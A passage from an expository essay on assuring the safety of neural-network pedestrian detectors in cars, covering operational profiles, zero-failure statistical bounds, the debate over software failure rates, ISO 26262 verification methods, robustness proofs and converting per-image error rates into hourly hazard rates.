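where the sum runs over all possible images. The network determines w, and the place, season and manner of driving determine Q. The failure probability is therefore a property of the network and the operational profile together, and a figure for the network alone is incomplete in the same way as a capacitor's failure rate without its temperature and voltage.

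Suppose, with invented figures, that the network is wrong on one image in 100,000 by day (10⁻⁵) and on one in 100 in rain at night (10⁻²). For simplicity, assume that the car drives only in these two conditions. If 1% of the images come from rainy nights, the overall failure probability is

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

If the manufacturer then sells the car in a wetter country, where the share is 5%, the same formula gives about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴.

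| Images from rainy nights | Failure probability per input | Share of errors from rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% |

The failure probability rises more than fourfold from the first country to the second, although the network is the same. If the developer publishes only the overall figure for the first country, people in the second cannot work out their own from it. If the developer publishes separate rates for day and rainy night, anyone who knows the local weather can combine them. This assumes that the images within each condition are similar in both places, which they may not be, since rain on a lit city street looks different from rain on a dark country road.

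The usual way of testing networks hides this dependence. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that developers measure performance on images held back from training, but almost always draw these at random from the same collection as the training images. The resulting error rate is correct for the collection's profile, but the profile on the road will differ, partly in ways that no one thought of. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell off gradually as the inputs moved away from the training data, so a small change in the profile may cause only a modest change in the rate. However, he tested particular models from 2020 or earlier, and the invented example shows that a shift of four percentage points can matter a great deal if the rates in the two conditions are far apart.

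The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A fixed network gives wrong answers at a stable rate if the operational profile is stable. Testing the network cannot show whether the profile is stable, because that depends on weather, traffic, fashion and where people drive.

### What a test without errors can show

With the failure probability defined in this way, statistics can put a limit on it. Suppose the developers draw n images independently from the operational profile and the network gets all of them right. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

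(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 images without an error, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. If it were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than 5%. For 99% confidence, they would need about 4,600 images without an error, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

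IEC 61508 contains a table based on the same formula in an annex on software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce it. At 95% confidence, SIL 4 requires 3 × 10⁵ demands without a failure for a system that acts on demand, or 3 × 10⁹ hours for one that works continuously. In both cases, 3/n comes out at the strict end of the SIL 4 range. (In the reproduced table, SIL 1 needs 3 × 10⁶ hours for 95% confidence but only 4.6 × 10⁵ for 99%. Greater confidence cannot require less evidence, so the second number is presumably a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶.)

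The same mathematics applies to networks, conventional programs and capacitors, but it requires independent trials, which are harder to obtain for a network than for a capacitor. Running a network ten times on the same 3,000 images gives 30,000 results but only 3,000 trials, because the repeats cannot turn out differently. Running a capacitor for another thousand hours, by contrast, gives new information. Video frames are also far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames last less than 17 minutes and may show only a few dozen pedestrians, each in hundreds of nearly identical images. The number of independent trials is then much closer to the number of pedestrians than to the number of frames.

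The trials must also come from the right profile. Suppose the developers test the invented network on 30,000 independent images, all taken by day. They have a 74% chance of seeing no errors, and would then report an upper bound of 10⁻⁴. This bound is correct for driving by day, but in the wetter country the true failure probability is about five times as high.

Finally, someone has to notice every error. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* warns that a conclusion drawn from software's field record fails if the version or the distribution of inputs differs from the intended future use, or if even one failure went undetected. In a test of the pedestrian network, the people who label the images have to detect the errors. If a labeller overlooks the same dark figure at the edge of the road as the network does, the test will count the network's miss as a correct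 answer.

### The older dispute over software failure rates

None of this reasoning depends on how the developers obtained the program. Engineers have argued for decades over whether it applies to conventional software.

In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue that probability applies to software failures, even though a program without faults never fails and a program with faults always fails in the circumstances that trigger them. They point out that the word "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures appear in use. Nobody can foresee all the inputs that a program will receive. Nobody knows which of them will make it fail, since the developers would otherwise have fixed the fault. Failures in use therefore appear at unpredictable times, and only probability can describe them. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that reliability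 theory suits software as well, or as badly, as it suits hardware and human beings, and that engineers may set a numerical target for a system even if some of its failures will come from design faults.

They also cite estimates from systems in service. One set of control and monitoring systems had a measured rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for functions that might affect safety. An analyst of American aviation records tentatively put the rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for software whose failures had led the regulator to order corrections, but found it extremely difficult to get trustworthy data.

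Opponents and supporters of software failure rates can agree about where the randomness lies. On a mailing list for safety engineers in March 2015, Nick Tudor, who works on software verification, objected to such rates on the grounds that the environment is random, not the software. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied that this was exactly his own view, and that he had been publishing on the subject since 1973. They disagreed about whether the resulting failure rate is useful.

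Daniels and Tudor argue that it usually is not. Statistical testing treats each run of a program as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a coin that has the same chance of heads every time. They object that this chance is not constant for software, and give several examples:

- A program adds 1 to a stored counter on each run and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run.
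- A program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it collects 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day.
- The software of the Ariane 5 rocket came from Ariane 4, and a small change in how the new rocket used it had catastrophic results.

Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples do not meet the conditions for using the Bernoulli model. Littlewood and Strigini also published a critical response.

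The counter example illustrates Ladkin's reply. The stored value affects the result, so it is part of the input, and 65,535 runs that count upwards from zero are not independent draws. If testers start each run from a random counter value, the program fails with a constant probability of 1 in 65,536, and the formula works. But they can only do this if they know that the counter matters. Daniels and Tudor are right that testers find it very hard to identify everything in the environment on which a program depends. Leap years are harmless to the pedestrian network, but rainy nights affect whether it fails, and a tester who has not thought of them will not sample them.

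Daniels and Tudor do accept that the Bernoulli model may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. A network that processes each camera frame separately also stores nothing between frames, so the objection about the counter does not apply to it, though it does apply to the rest of the system if that tracks pedestrians between frames. In this respect a pedestrian detector is easier to test statistically than much conventional software.

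They also say that the statistical models require a test without failures and that testers must start again after each failure. The 3/n formula does require this, but the method in general does not. With one error in n trials, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, and developers can calculate a bound for any number of errors as long as they do not change the network.

### What the standards decline to do

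Several standards seem to support the opponents. DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, states in passages quoted by Daniels and Tudor that developing software to a certain level of rigour does not give it a failure rate. It also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the program's structure or how quickly developers found defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Lohn quotes a similar passage from MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, which says that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. The software tool company LDRA reproduces the standard's reason, which is that software is generally specific to one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

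These passages mostly concern attempts to infer a failure rate without testing the finished program on realistic inputs, which is narrower than a claim that software has no failure rate. An engineer can look up a capacitor's failure rate in a handbook because many similar capacitors have already served elsewhere, but no such handbook can exist for a new program. This is a good argument against giving the pedestrian network a rate borrowed from another network or inferred from its ASIL, but a weak one against a rate that developers measure by running this network on 100,000 labelled images. IEC 61508 even recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, although it acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

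### Why a rate does not make a network hardware

If a network has a failure rate because its inputs are random, then conventional software has one too. For example, a race condition may occur once in several months, and a program that fails on leap days fails once every four years. Engineers leave such rates out of their calculations only because they treat them as negligible. Estimating a failure rate for a brake controller's software does not make that software hardware, and the same is true of a neural network.

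| | Capacitor | Conventional program | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies from one trial to the next | The state of the part, and its load | The inputs and stored values | The inputs |
| Same conditions again | It may fail where it worked before | Same result | Same result |
| Another copy in the same conditions | It fails at a different time | It fails too | It fails too |
| Failures that developers expect after release | Yes, at an estimated rate | Few, and treated as negligible | Yes, at a rate they can see in tests |

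The network matches the program in every row but the last, where it matches the capacitor. The resemblance to the capacitor concerns how common the failures are and what the developers know about them, not whether the failures are random. Copies of a network also fail together across a fleet, which matters for any calculation that assumes parts fail independently.

Delseny and colleagues call learned models fundamentally stochastic and conventional software essentially deterministic. This contrast is wrong for a frozen network. They propose that a system's specification should include an acceptable error rate for the model. The proposal does not depend on the contrast, since a simpler reason for it is that the model's error rate is too high to ignore.

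They come close to this reason themselves when they compare a model's errors with the risk acceptable for the whole system. If the errors are much more frequent than that risk allows, a stricter development process will not help, and the system needs separate protection against them. If the two are of similar size, engineers must control both the model's errors and ordinary development faults. If the errors are far rarer, the existing software rules are enough. These three cases depend only on the error rate, so the comparison would work equally well for a conventional program with a known and troublesome fault.

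### Measuring a rate and looking for causes

A failure rate reported with its profile can still be a poor guide to improving the network. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits in 2023 and released as a preprint in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf objects on this ground to techniques made for random failures. She singles out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, trace the effects and decide which failures need attention. Engineers know what each hardware part should do, how often it fails and how long repairs take. Khlaaf argues that they lack such knowledge for a learned model, and that analysing parts separately misses failures that arise from the behaviour of the whole system.

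She adds that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An inspector who checks the pedestrian network's training program will find nothing in it about rainy nights. She therefore wants developers to also look for faults in the origin and handling of the data, and to analyse hazards for the whole system within a stated range of operating conditions.

The failure probability would indeed still be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ if the errors were spread evenly over all conditions, and the developers would then need a different remedy. But her own method also needs probabilities, because it rates each hazard by combining its severity with its likelihood. She leaves how to determine the likelihood to further research, and a measured error rate could help determine it. She also calls the behaviour of learned models non-deterministic. For a frozen network, this is the same loose use of the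 word that leads others to compare networks with hardware.

A version of FMEA for machine learning is a test of how far her objection applies. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues presented it in *The ML FMEA* in June 2025. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and Seifert works for TÜV Rheinland. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine the steps of production, rather than the familiar hardware version, which examines the parts of a product. They divide model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and list possible failures and remedies for each.

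In process FMEA, a team rates every possible failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. For example, ratings of 9, 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 would give 252, and the team would deal with that failure before one that scored 60. The ratings are judgements, so the number ranks problems but does not estimate a failure rate.

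The method could reveal the cause of the errors on rainy nights before anyone measured them. For the step where developers request data, Schmitt and colleagues list incomplete requests, which lead to gaps in the training set, and late requests, which can leave a model with outdated data after the seasons have changed. As a remedy, they suggest that requests specify conditions such as season, time of day, and rain or snow. For the next step, they recommend collecting a wide variety of scenes, including rare ones. They also list problems with handling data. For example, if the clocks of the cameras, radar and laser sensors disagree, the system combines measurements from different moments.

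Khlaaf's objection therefore applies to FMEA of hardware parts but not to this version, which assumes nothing about random failures and looks for causes in the data and the process, as she recommends. However, the team will find only the failures it can imagine, and an entry such as "incomplete data" does not specify that rainy nights are missing. The ratings also do not show whether a remedy was sufficient.

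Measurement can help with both problems. If developers record errors separately for each condition, they can see from the 10⁻² error rate on rainy nights where to look. Suppose they trace it to a shortage of such images, collect more and retrain, and the rate falls to 10⁻³. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving, the overall failure probability drops from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With only a single overall rate, they could have seen the improvement, but not what to fix or whether driving by day had become worse.

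Removing the causes of a network's errors does complicate measuring its error rate. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program with ten failures in 10,000 hours, all since repaired, is not equivalent to one that ran for 10,000 hours without any, because the repaired program probably has further faults. Developers who retrain a network must likewise measure its error rate again for each version they want to make a claim about. They need new test images each time, because the images that revealed the problem have influenced the new training set and no longer give an unbiased test.

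## What software verification methods can show about a network

If a network counts as software, Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies to it, and its developers have to work through the standard's tables of methods. The methods in those tables are meant for code that a person wrote. In a car that uses a network to detect pedestrians, the inference program is such code. It loads the weights, multiplies and adds, and passes on the result. But nothing in this program is specific to pedestrians, and the developers could use it unchanged for a network that reads traffic signs. The weights, which nobody wrote, are what let the system tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

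Salay and colleagues use this division to sort faults. If a connection inside the network changes at random while the car is driving, they attribute the fault to the conventional software that runs the network. They attribute a gap in the training set or an unsuitable network structure to the learned part. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then assessed how far each requirement in the 2011 edition of Part 6 makes sense for a learned component, and proposed replacements where it does not.

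### Tracing requirements

Part 6 calls for a chain from each safety goal through the software requirements and design to the code and its tests. An assessor who follows the chain in both directions can find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement justifies. The inference program fits this scheme well, because a requirement to process each frame within 33 milliseconds, or to reject a damaged file of weights, can be traced to particular lines of code.

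The requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be traced to particular weights in a network, because no group of weights implements any single part of it. The sentence is clear, but nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki therefore allow machine learning only for requirements that developers cannot specify completely, and developers must program the rest. They would have to program the detection of any obstacle within 10 metres, because radar, laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can do it, but they could use machine learning to detect pedestrians.

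For requirements that pass, they ask for two substitutes. The first is the strongest partial specification that the developers can find. It may contain conditions on the output, such as a maximum height for pedestrians, and it may contain invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the answer:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the network and g is the change, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow. Such a rule applies to an unlimited number of images, unlike a training set, which is a finite list. The second substitute is a specification of the data, which sets out what the training and test images must contain and requires more examples where the risk is higher. Developers can trace a requirement such as "pedestrians in rain at night" to part of the data set and check that the images are there, but they cannot trace it to the weights.

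Partial specifications have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They give "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head" as a sufficient condition for a pedestrian, but a program can check this only if it can already recognise legs and arms, which are as hard to define as a pedestrian. Shifting an image by one pixel avoids the problem because it operates directly on the image, but adding realistic snow does not, because that is usually done with another trained network.

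### Reading and analysing code

In a walk-through or an inspection, people read the code and look for mistakes. A careful reviewer could find the race condition that mixes two camera frames. To help reviewers, Part 6 lists eight topics for coding guidelines and ten design principles, such as avoiding recursion and never using one variable name for two purposes. The reviews, guidelines and design principles all work for the inference program.

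A reviewer of a network's weights sees several million numbers. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if a pedestrian detector were readable, anyone could spot bad logic in it, even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians. They want developers to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job and to justify any choice that is harder to read. They also discuss tools that explain a network's answers, for instance by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Such an explanation can support a safety argument only if it reflects the network's actual calculation, so they reject as evidence the output of systems that learn to produce the justification a person might give.

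Reviewers can still read what the developers wrote to produce the weights. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two functional safety experts how to adapt inspection to networks, and arrived at inspecting the training tools and the network's architecture. This can catch a mistake in the training program, but reviewers would also have to inspect the data to notice that umbrellas are missing from the training images.

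Static analysis replaces the human reader with a tool that examines code without running it. The tool finds variables that the program reads before setting them, code that can never run, and accesses beyond the end of an array. A clean result is good evidence that the inference program will do the arithmetic it is supposed to, but the result would be the same if the weights were random numbers. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the nearest counterpart for a learned model is using a solver to check a stated property of the whole network, which is a form of formal verification.

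### Testing

A requirements-based test compares the program's output with the required output. Testers of the inference program can calculate the right answer for a tiny network by hand. They can also run the full network on a development computer and in the car and compare the results, which resembles the back-to-back test in Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki classify that test as inapplicable to learned components. This seems too strict, because engineers often convert a network to lower-precision arithmetic for the car's processor, and the test can show whether the conversion changed the network's answers.

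The weights are tested on labelled images, and the software and hardware approaches differ most in how they treat errors on that test. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as implying that every failure on the test set is serious, at every ASIL, and needs careful assessment. They explain that a hardware component with a very low error rate could be acceptable, because nobody can eliminate random hardware failures. Software developers, however, can eliminate every error on an input they know about. Suppose the pedestrian network makes one error on 3,000 independent test images. With 95% confidence, its failure probability is below about 1.6 in a thousand, which would satisfy a limit of two in a thousand. Under Part 6, the developers would still have to explain the error and deal with it.

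A team whose network fails on a test image can add the image to the training set and retrain, but it then needs fresh test images, on which the new network will probably make other errors. A strict rule of no failures also gives teams a reason to test less, because passing is easier with 100 test images than with 10,000. Salay and Czarnecki instead accept a maximum error rate for the component, which depends on its safety requirements and ASIL, and testing aims to get below it. So even a careful attempt to keep the network under the software rules ends up including a permitted error rate. Salay and Czarnecki also require the team to find out why each test passed or failed, which an error rate alone would not require. For example, a network might detect a pedestrian for the wrong reason, only because there is a zebra crossing under her feet.

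Equivalence classes and boundary values help testers choose inputs. If a warning should sound above 50 km/h, all speeds up to 50 form one class and all higher speeds form another. The tester tries one or two speeds from each class and the values around 50. A few tests are enough because the code handles every speed in a class the same way. For the inference program, sensible boundaries include a completely black image and a scene with more objects than the output list can hold.

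Salay and Czarnecki consider these methods directly applicable to a learned component with a partial specification, and would use them to plan the data set. Henriksson and colleagues found it unclear how to interpret equivalence classes for deep learning. Weather, distance and posture are useful classes for deciding which images to collect, but testers can't infer from one member of a class how the network will handle the rest, because nothing guarantees that it handles two pedestrians in the rain alike. They therefore need many images from each class, which turns a method from the software tables into a statistical one that gives an error rate for each class, as in the earlier example of driving by day and on rainy nights.

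Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. The most demanding of the three, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. A gap in coverage means that either a test is missing or the code has no purpose. In an inference program, processing a single photograph may run nearly every line, so testers can reach almost full statement coverage without learning anything about the weights.

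Researchers have proposed replacements for code coverage, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. Salay and Czarnecki accept that such measures can serve the same purpose as the original ones. However, a programmer can look at a branch that never ran and say which situation it was written for, while nobody can tell from an inactive neuron which kind of pedestrian is missing from the tests. Henriksson and colleagues consider it irrelevant whether a network has full branch coverage and would rather know how strongly its output reacts to small disturbances of the input.

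### How much of Part 6 remains

Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 techniques for individual software units into those that developers can use as they are, those that need adapting and those that do not apply. About 40% did not apply. The directly usable techniques were mostly ones that ignore how a component works inside, such as analysis of boundary values and error guessing. Many of these were highly recommended, but mainly at the lower ASILs, so they are less relevant to the most dangerous functions.

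The later report by Salay and Czarnecki counts 83 methods in Part 6 instead of 75, presumably because it includes eight topics for coding guidelines that the first count left out. It also gives separate scores to two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the lack of a readable implementation. A highly recommended method has a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1. The score is the total weight of the methods that remain usable divided by the total weight of all the methods, averaged over the four ASILs. With two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4, if only one of the highly recommended methods remained usable.

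| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

"Verification" here covers reviews, analyses and proofs, which depend heavily on readability, while testing hardly depends on it at all. The pedestrian network has both obstacles, and Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination. But a method that works despite both obstacles must also work despite either one, so the network's scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

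These figures count methods, and a method that still applies may find very little. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) object in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that the analysis does not cover how well the remaining techniques deal with the new kinds of failure and hazard. They also put the usable or adaptable share of the highly recommended unit techniques at 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% that Salay and colleagues rule out regardless of the degree of recommendation. They consider Part 6 too narrow a starting point and would extend the existing documents at every stage, from the first definition of the function to monitoring after release, while leaving the structure of ISO 26262 intact.

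Failure analysis is one area where Salay and colleagues see no gap in the standard. They argue that learned components have distinctive faults, but that these all lead to the same type of failure, a wrong output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software also take this form, so the standard's existing advice applies. This argument is convincing for the consequences of a failure, since missing a pedestrian for half a second has the same effects whether someone programmed or trained the detector. But the analysis must also cover what could cause the miss and how to prevent it, which is much harder for a trained detector.

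### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction, as Braband and Schäbe observed. Such a system might detect that a sensor has failed, diagnose the fault and choose a new way to keep a plant running. It would act in abnormal situations that its developers could hardly test in advance. Radlak and colleagues state the recommendation more broadly, writing that the standard explicitly recommends not using artificial intelligence. A recommendation that broad would leave little point in adapting software methods to networks.

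A pedestrian detector performs a normal function in normal operation, and developers can test it on as many ordinary scenes as they can label. The entry therefore neither forbids such a network nor supports it. Developers may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify it. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before deep networks became common in camera systems, so one line in it is unlikely to settle whether such networks are acceptable.

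### What practitioners thought in 2018

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with Swedish engineers, held in a research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The questions the participants left open included whether they could treat a network's misclassifications as "hardware failures", whether the ISO 26262 target values for hardware would then apply, and what complete test coverage could mean for a network.

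Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly in Europe, including 20 in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features that use machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents rated five kinds of solution, giving the highest marks to simulated test cases and the lowest to probabilistic methods, which include failure rates.

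The survey is weak evidence against failure rates because none of the respondents considered themselves experts in machine learning, about half had only a basic awareness of it, and they were not asked about failure rates specifically. It does show that engineers did not arrive at the hardware approach simply because they liked statistics. The workshops favoured a safety cage, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to conventional software.

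Henriksson and colleagues worked in the continuation of the same project. They started from the 27 unit-level methods that Part 6 highly recommends at ASIL D, seven of which need adapting for machine learning. Based on two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, they suggested placing requirements on the training and architecture instead of the finished network, measuring the network's sensitivity to disturbances, and designing tests that reveal when it is uncertain or outside its training domain. The first suggestion anticipates the 2025 FMEA for machine learning, which looks for failures in the development steps. All these opinions date from 2018, when the first edition of ISO 26262 was still in force.

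### What a proof says about the weights

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Developers might prove, for example, that the inference program never writes outside its own memory. They can also apply the method to the weights, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, even if it is unreadable.

The property usually verified is local robustness. Developers take a labelled photograph, let every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in the resulting region. If each pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale image can move up or down by up to two grey levels, it has five possible values, and the region contains 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images. That number has almost 7,000 digits, so testing every image is impossible.

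The main difficulty in verifying a network is the amount of calculation. In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If the sum can have either sign within the region, the solver has to consider both cases. Thirty such units give about a billion combinations, and a network for camera images has far more units. Solvers can rule out many combinations early, but not always enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) names the size of the model and the number of input values as the main limits on such yes-or-no methods. That judgement is five years old, so it does not establish how large a network current tools can handle.

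A proof that a network gives the same answer throughout a region of inputs does not show that the answer is right. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. They therefore use a stricter property, astuteness, which requires the network to give the true label throughout the region. Checking this requires knowing the true label, which must be the same for the whole region.

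Under the software approach, such a proof is about the best evidence a developer can have. It shows that one stated requirement, that small disturbances must not hide this pedestrian, holds in every case the requirement covers. If the solver finds an image that violates the requirement, the developers have found a fault that matters even if no camera will ever record that exact image. Engineers who think in failure rates would weight the same image by its chance of appearing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that test methods which ignore the operational profile are likely to waste effort on unrealistic or very rare images. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use.

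### Turning a proof into a failure probability

A proof can lower the bound on a network's failure probability only to the extent that the proved regions cover real operation. Let c be the share of the operational profile inside the proved regions and q the failure probability outside them. Inside, the network makes no errors, so

p = c × 0 + (1 − c) × q = (1 − c) q

Suppose the target for the overall failure rate p is 10⁻⁴ and the proofs cover 90% of operation. Then q, the failure rate in the uncovered part, may be as high as 10⁻⁴/0.1, or 10⁻³. By the 3/n rule, the network must process about 3,000 labelled images from the uncovered part without an error, instead of about 30,000 from the whole profile.

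| Share covered by proof | Permitted failure probability outside | Error-free labelled images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| 90% | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 99% | 10⁻² | 300 |

The proofs reduce the number of images that need labelling, but not the amount of driving. Test cars still have to record about 30,000 independent images to find 3,000 outside the proved regions, and a program then discards the nine in ten that fall inside. The bound also depends on a correct estimate of how much of operation the proofs cover. If they cover only 80% rather than 90%, the same 3,000 images support a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

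In principle, developers can easily measure the share by recording images on the road and counting how many lie within ε of a photograph for which they have a proof. The count needs no labels. For camera images, the share will be close to zero, even though the region around each photograph contains an astronomical number of images. When a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a bright wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat can change by a hundred grey levels or more. The next video frame may therefore lie outside a region that allows a change of only two grey levels per pixel.

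Developers would prefer to prove something about "pedestrians at 20 metres in daylight", which could cover a large share of operation. A solver needs this condition expressed as constraints on pixels, which the grounding problem prevents. Even if developers could write those constraints, the share covered would depend on the operational profile. The same proof for daylight would cover a smaller share in a country with long winter nights.

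### Combining robustness with an operational profile

Zhao and colleagues developed a reliability model that does not need the answer inside a region to be all or nothing. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each, the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls into the cell and the share λᵢ of inputs within the cell that the network gets wrong. The failure probability of the network is then

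λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

This is the same weighted sum as for day and rainy night, with cells in place of the two conditions. A complete proof for a cell would set its λᵢ to zero, so the 90% example is the same formula with two cells. Developers can thus use proofs for the cells where they have them and sampled estimates for the rest.

Zhao and colleagues use a challenge from Siemens Mobility as their running example. It matches the task at the end of Braband and Schäbe's paper, with two classes of points in a unit square. They found that points of different classes were always at least 0.004013 apart. They therefore divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, so that each cell should contain only one class. To estimate the operational profile, they placed a small bell curve on every data point and added up the curves. They then drew random points within each cell, ran the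 classifier on them and counted the wrong answers. The upper confidence bound is the estimate of λ plus a multiple of its standard error, about 1.64 for 95% confidence.

The method depends on knowing the right answer in each cell. If a cell contains data points of only one class, that class is the answer. If it contains points of more than one class, Zhao and colleagues cautiously assume that the classifier is always wrong there. Many cells contain no data, so for these they run the classifier on random points in the cell and take its most common output as the right answer. They acknowledge that this assumes the classifier does better than chance in every cell, and they present the assumption as a compromise.

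This is risky for safety, because if a classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong label wins the vote and the model records no errors there. Under the paper's formulas, a cell without observed errors also adds nothing to the uncertainty, whereas the 3/n rule would still allow an error share of 3% after 100 correct samples. So both the estimate and the bound could miss the person lying between the rails, who never appeared in the training data. The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, although each bell curve spreads over many neighbouring cells. This can make the bound look tighter than it is.

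Scaling the cells up to images is even harder. If a small image of 28 by 28 pixels had 250 steps along each of its 784 dimensions, it would need 250⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with about 1,900 digits. Zhao and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that, in real image collections, the distance within which the true label stays the same is typically three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. This permits larger cells, but there would still be far too many to list. Zhao and colleagues regard the poor scaling and the lack of labelled data as inherent difficulties in assessing such networks, which their model exposes rather than causes.

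Dong and colleagues extended the model, aiming to make it more scalable, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They start from a limit for the whole vehicle, for example that it must be at least as safe as a human operator, and use a fault tree to derive a limit for the network. They also defend using a proportion of errors instead of a proof. They argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is sufficient to show that errors are rare enough, and neither necessary nor realistic to show that there are none. Engineers who already allow for a rate of failure can accept this argument, but software developers cannot rely on it under Part 6. They must still treat a known wrong answer as a fault and explain it, even if it lies in a cell that the car will hardly ever enter.

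## Measuring an error rate and turning it into a hazard rate

Engineers who accept a permitted error rate still have to measure it and compare it with a limit such as 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Under the hardware approach, they do this in six steps:

1. Decide which wrong outputs are dangerous.
2. Collect inputs in the proportions in which they will occur in use.
3. Label the inputs with the right answers.
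4. Run the network and compute an upper confidence bound on its dangerous errors per input.
5. Convert errors per input into dangerous events per hour.
6. Compare the result with the target.

The fourth step is routine, and the 3/n rule covers its simplest case. The other steps depend on judgements about roads, people and vehicles, which can change the result by a factor of more than a million.

### Errors per image and events per hour

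The pedestrian network can miss a person, report one where there is nobody, draw the box in the wrong place or mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian. Developers have to decide which of these errors count. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a study of obstacle detection for driverless freight trains, treats an error as a hazard only if the network reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. A false alarm just stops the train. A car that brakes for a false alarm can be hit from behind, so its developers need one limit for missed pedestrians and another for braking without cause.

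Suppose that the developers test the network on a million independent images and find no dangerous error. With 95% confidence, the error probability is then below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image. A car that processes 10 images a second processes 36,000 an hour, and

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 36,000 ≈ 0.11

If every error were dangerous, the test would therefore allow a dangerous error about every nine hours. The customary ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour is about 11 million times lower. To meet it in this way, the network could make at most

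10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³

errors per image, and the developers would need about 11 trillion independent images without an error to show it. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, cite a similar estimate, that an error probability of about 10⁻¹² calls for a sample of about 10¹³.

A slower camera would not reduce the hours of driving needed. At one image a second, the permitted error probability per image would be ten times higher, so the developers would need a tenth as many images, but each hour of driving would also supply a tenth as many.

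### Counting encounters

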